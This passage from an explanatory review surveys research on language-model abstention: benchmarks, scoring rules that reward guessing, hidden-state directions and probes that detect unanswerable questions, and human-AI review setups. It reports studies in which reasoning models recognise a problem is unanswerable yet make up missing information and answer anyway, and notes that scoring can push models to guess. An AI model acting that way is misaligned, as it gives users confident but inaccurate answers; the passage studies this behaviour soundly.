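| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | about 48% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only 5.05 percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Models' general tendency to abstain varied far more, from 0% to 63%. A model's high abstention rate on unanswerable questions is therefore hard to interpret without its rate on answerable ones.

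Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as false because the right answer was available. But a model that can't recall an obscure finding is right to decline, whatever the options are. By that standard Astra did well. It answered 37% of these questions and got about 8% of its answers wrong, while Sol answered almost all of them and got about 42% wrong. Because Astra declined so often, though, it gave the right answer to only about 34% of the questions, compared with about 57% for Sol.

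Astra was much worse at detecting that no option was right. It still chose an answer 26% of the time after the correct option was removed, so it apparently picked another option in most of the cases where it would otherwise have answered. A model can therefore be good at declining questions it can't answer correctly but poor at recognising questions with no valid answer. Some of these errors may come from flaws in the questions, which no expert in Arctic science checked.

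#### How scoring affects guessing

Most tests score both wrong answers and abstentions as zero, so guessing can't lower a model's score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall, to penalise wrong answers. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero.

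Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answered 79% of questions correctly. These figures imply that it answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. So when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon did so in only 4% of such cases. A low rate isn't enough to judge a model by, because a model could achieve one by declining almost every question. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate.

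The net score still encourages a fair amount of guessing. A right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer lost 10 points, the model should answer only when it is more than about 91% likely to be right. A model tuned to do well on this test could therefore answer too often in settings where errors do more harm.

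### Detecting a missing answer in hidden states

A system could decline unanswerable questions more reliably if the model's hidden states showed that information was missing. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) tested this in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, using questions that the model has to answer from a given passage. A question is unanswerable if the passage doesn't contain the answer.

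They computed the difference between the mean hidden states for unanswerable and answerable questions at every layer and at several positions between the end of the question and the start of the response. They added each of these candidate directions to the hidden states in turn and kept the one that most increased the probability that the model would begin its response with "unanswerable". All these positions come before the response, so the forecast is also made before the response.

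The tests used Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on four datasets. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the direction did slightly worse than a classifier fitted to the hidden states. The direction transferred much better to new datasets, where the share of unanswerable questions it detected fell by 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for the classifier.

The cutoff transferred less well than the ranking, as it did for success forecasts. In Llama, a direction found on the multi-step questions of MuSiQue detected only 18.5% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a set based on Wikipedia passages. After the researchers reset the cutoff using SQuAD examples, the same direction detected 78.1%. With similar adjustments, the directions worked fairly well on questions that are subjective or have no agreed answer, with F1 scores between 71% and 79%. Scores were lower for questions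 with false premises, at 59% to 62%. This may be because a model needs to know the fact that contradicts a false premise to spot it, while the directions came from tasks that involved comparing a question with a passage.

Pushing the hidden states strongly along the direction made the models decline 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. The direction therefore controls whether the models decline, but a fixed push doesn't help them decline the right questions. Lavi and colleagues didn't compare the direction with a text-only baseline, such as a separate program that reads the question and the passage, which might detect missing answers just as well.

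#### Models that notice a problem and answer anyway

For mathematics problems, the evidence becomes clearer as the model works. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models problems with missing or contradictory information and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved. The models often failed, either by making up the missing information and giving an answer or by reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

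The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of space, the model answered at least once that it didn't know. They conclude that the models recognise the flaw but don't act on it. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because each attempt had many interruptions and one such answer was enough to count it. When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave a correct reason, but that request already reveals that something is wrong.

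Their probe, trained on hidden states from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, provides better evidence. Its accuracy rose steadily during the reasoning and was above 80% by the end for most models. A forecast made before the first word would therefore miss some information, presumably because a model may have to attempt a problem before it becomes clear that a number is missing.

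Liu and colleagues used this signal to intervene during the model's reasoning and encourage it to decline to answer. Even the smallest effect on their main test set was large.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems | Correct on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
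| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

With the method, R1-Distill-Llama-8B also wrote less than half as much on the unanswerable problems. Accuracy on the answerable ones fell by at most about 2.5 points. So a system can abstain much better if it monitors the model's reasoning for signs that a problem is unanswerable than if it relies on the model to stop by itself.

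### Experiments with human reviewers

In the most informative experiment on passing work to people, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) built an AI system that searches the web and rates whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini models is accurate. The system rated each of 1,918 sentences 50 times. Its final rating was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of the 50 ratings that matched it. The researchers also hired 475 people through Prolific, a study recruitment service, to rate the same sentences.

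The AI rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while a majority vote of about five or six people rated 80.6% correctly. But people did better on the 280 sentences (about 15% of the total) where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, rating 71.3% correctly compared with the AI's 60.5%. Using people's ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly exaggerated.

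The published figures imply that rating 280 sentences, at 5.5 ratings each and 25.2 ratings an hour, takes roughly 61 hours. This produced about 30 more correct ratings, so avoiding each error took about two hours of work. The reviewers were far less reliable than the checker in the earlier example, who missed only 5% of errors. Replacing the AI's rating lowered the chance of error by 10.8 percentage points, so it makes sense only if avoiding an error is worth more than about nine sets of human ratings.

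#### Helping the reviewer

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of showing reviewers some of the AI's work. Individual reviewers judged 69.3% of the 280 uncertain sentences correctly without help and 73.3% when they saw search results and quoted evidence. No other form of help produced a significant improvement. Reviewers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right, but significantly worse than unassisted reviewers when it was wrong.

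The combined system reached 91.3% with a majority vote of reviewers who saw the evidence. But these reviewers rated sentences later than the unassisted group, and many had probably practised in the meantime. In an even later round, unassisted reviewers were more accurate than before, and the combined system reached 90.3% with them. Practice may therefore explain about half of the two-point gain. The evidence no longer helped reviewers in that later round, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

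#### Using records of past reviews

A system can also estimate the chance of error from earlier reviews of similar decisions. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, did this with the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. GPT-5-mini had to decide whether each change in a patient's drugs began a new stage of treatment. If clinicians have reviewed *n* similar decisions and overturned *e* of them, the estimated chance of error is

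(*e* + 4π) / (*n* + 4)

where π is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians decide such cases. If π is 0.2 and clinicians have overturned 5 of 10 decisions, the estimate rises to 0.41.

The researchers simulated different ways of choosing which patients clinicians should review so that no more than 5% of all patients would be left with an uncorrected error.

| How the system chose patients | Share needing review |
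|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| By the model's stated confidence | 62.2% |
| By records of similar decisions | 44.6% |
| With perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

The records worked well because the errors were concentrated in a few kinds of decision. Changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 8.7% of changes but 34% of errors, while switches to a different class of drug made up 62.6% of changes but only 5.4% of errors. An operator could keep similar records for recall and reasoning questions, but two categories would probably be too broad. The simulation treated the clinicians' past decisions as always correct, so it shows how many reviews each method needs but not how often reviewers make mistakes.

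Sometimes only the person knows the answer. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a model predicted how individuals would answer survey questions. It answered for them when its confidence was above 75%, which covered 51.1% of 3,784 responses, and left the rest to them. Its answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on the rating scale, so it made substantial errors even with this fairly strict cutoff.

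All of these systems require the model to answer first, or at least to compute the probabilities of its possible answers. This is less of a drawback here than when deciding whether to search, because a model's answer usually costs much less than a person's time and the reviewer needs an answer to check. A forecast from the question alone would be more useful if the person were answering the question instead of checking the model's answer, since the system could pass the question on immediately.

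### Telling the reviewer what to check

A system that predicts a question's type could also give the reviewer an instruction, such as "check this fact" or "check this derivation". None of these experiments tested whether that would help.

The closest evidence is about which errors reviewers should see. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should consider how easily a reviewer could fix an error as well as how likely the error is. They built a set of 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and assumed reviewers could check 144. Ranking answers by risk alone caught about 43 errors that could be corrected directly from the evidence. Ranking them by risk, ease of repair and severity caught about 102, although both methods caught almost the same total number of errors.

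A wrong number copied from a table, like a wrong fact, is easy to correct. A conclusion that claims more than the evidence supports is harder to correct because the reviewer has to reconstruct the argument. In one run, the second method left only 6.7% of the wrong numbers unchecked but missed every overstated conclusion. The severity of the remaining errors was also higher than with ranking by risk alone. A system that favoured quick fact checks could therefore leave flawed derivations for users to find. The study involved no human reviewers, and the researchers themselves set how easy each kind of error was to repair.

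*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) comes closer to dividing up the reviewer's task. It splits the assessment of a research paper into ten aspects and refers only some of them to a person for judgement. But it tested the idea on past peer reviews, so it can't show how reviewers would respond to being directed to one part of an answer.

Telling a reviewer where to look could easily do harm when the forecast is wrong or the question needs both recall and reasoning. Suppose a model calculates Einstein's age in 1900 by recalling the wrong birth year and subtracting correctly. A reviewer told to check the reasoning will find nothing wrong with it. Jain and colleagues found that reviewers relied too heavily on the AI's verdict, and reviewers might also rely too heavily on an instruction about where to look.

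Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the same set of answers with no instruction, the correct instruction or the wrong one. They would need to include mixed questions and record the errors caught and the time taken. Comparing the results for correct and wrong instructions would show how accurate a type prediction must be to help reviewers more than it misleads them.
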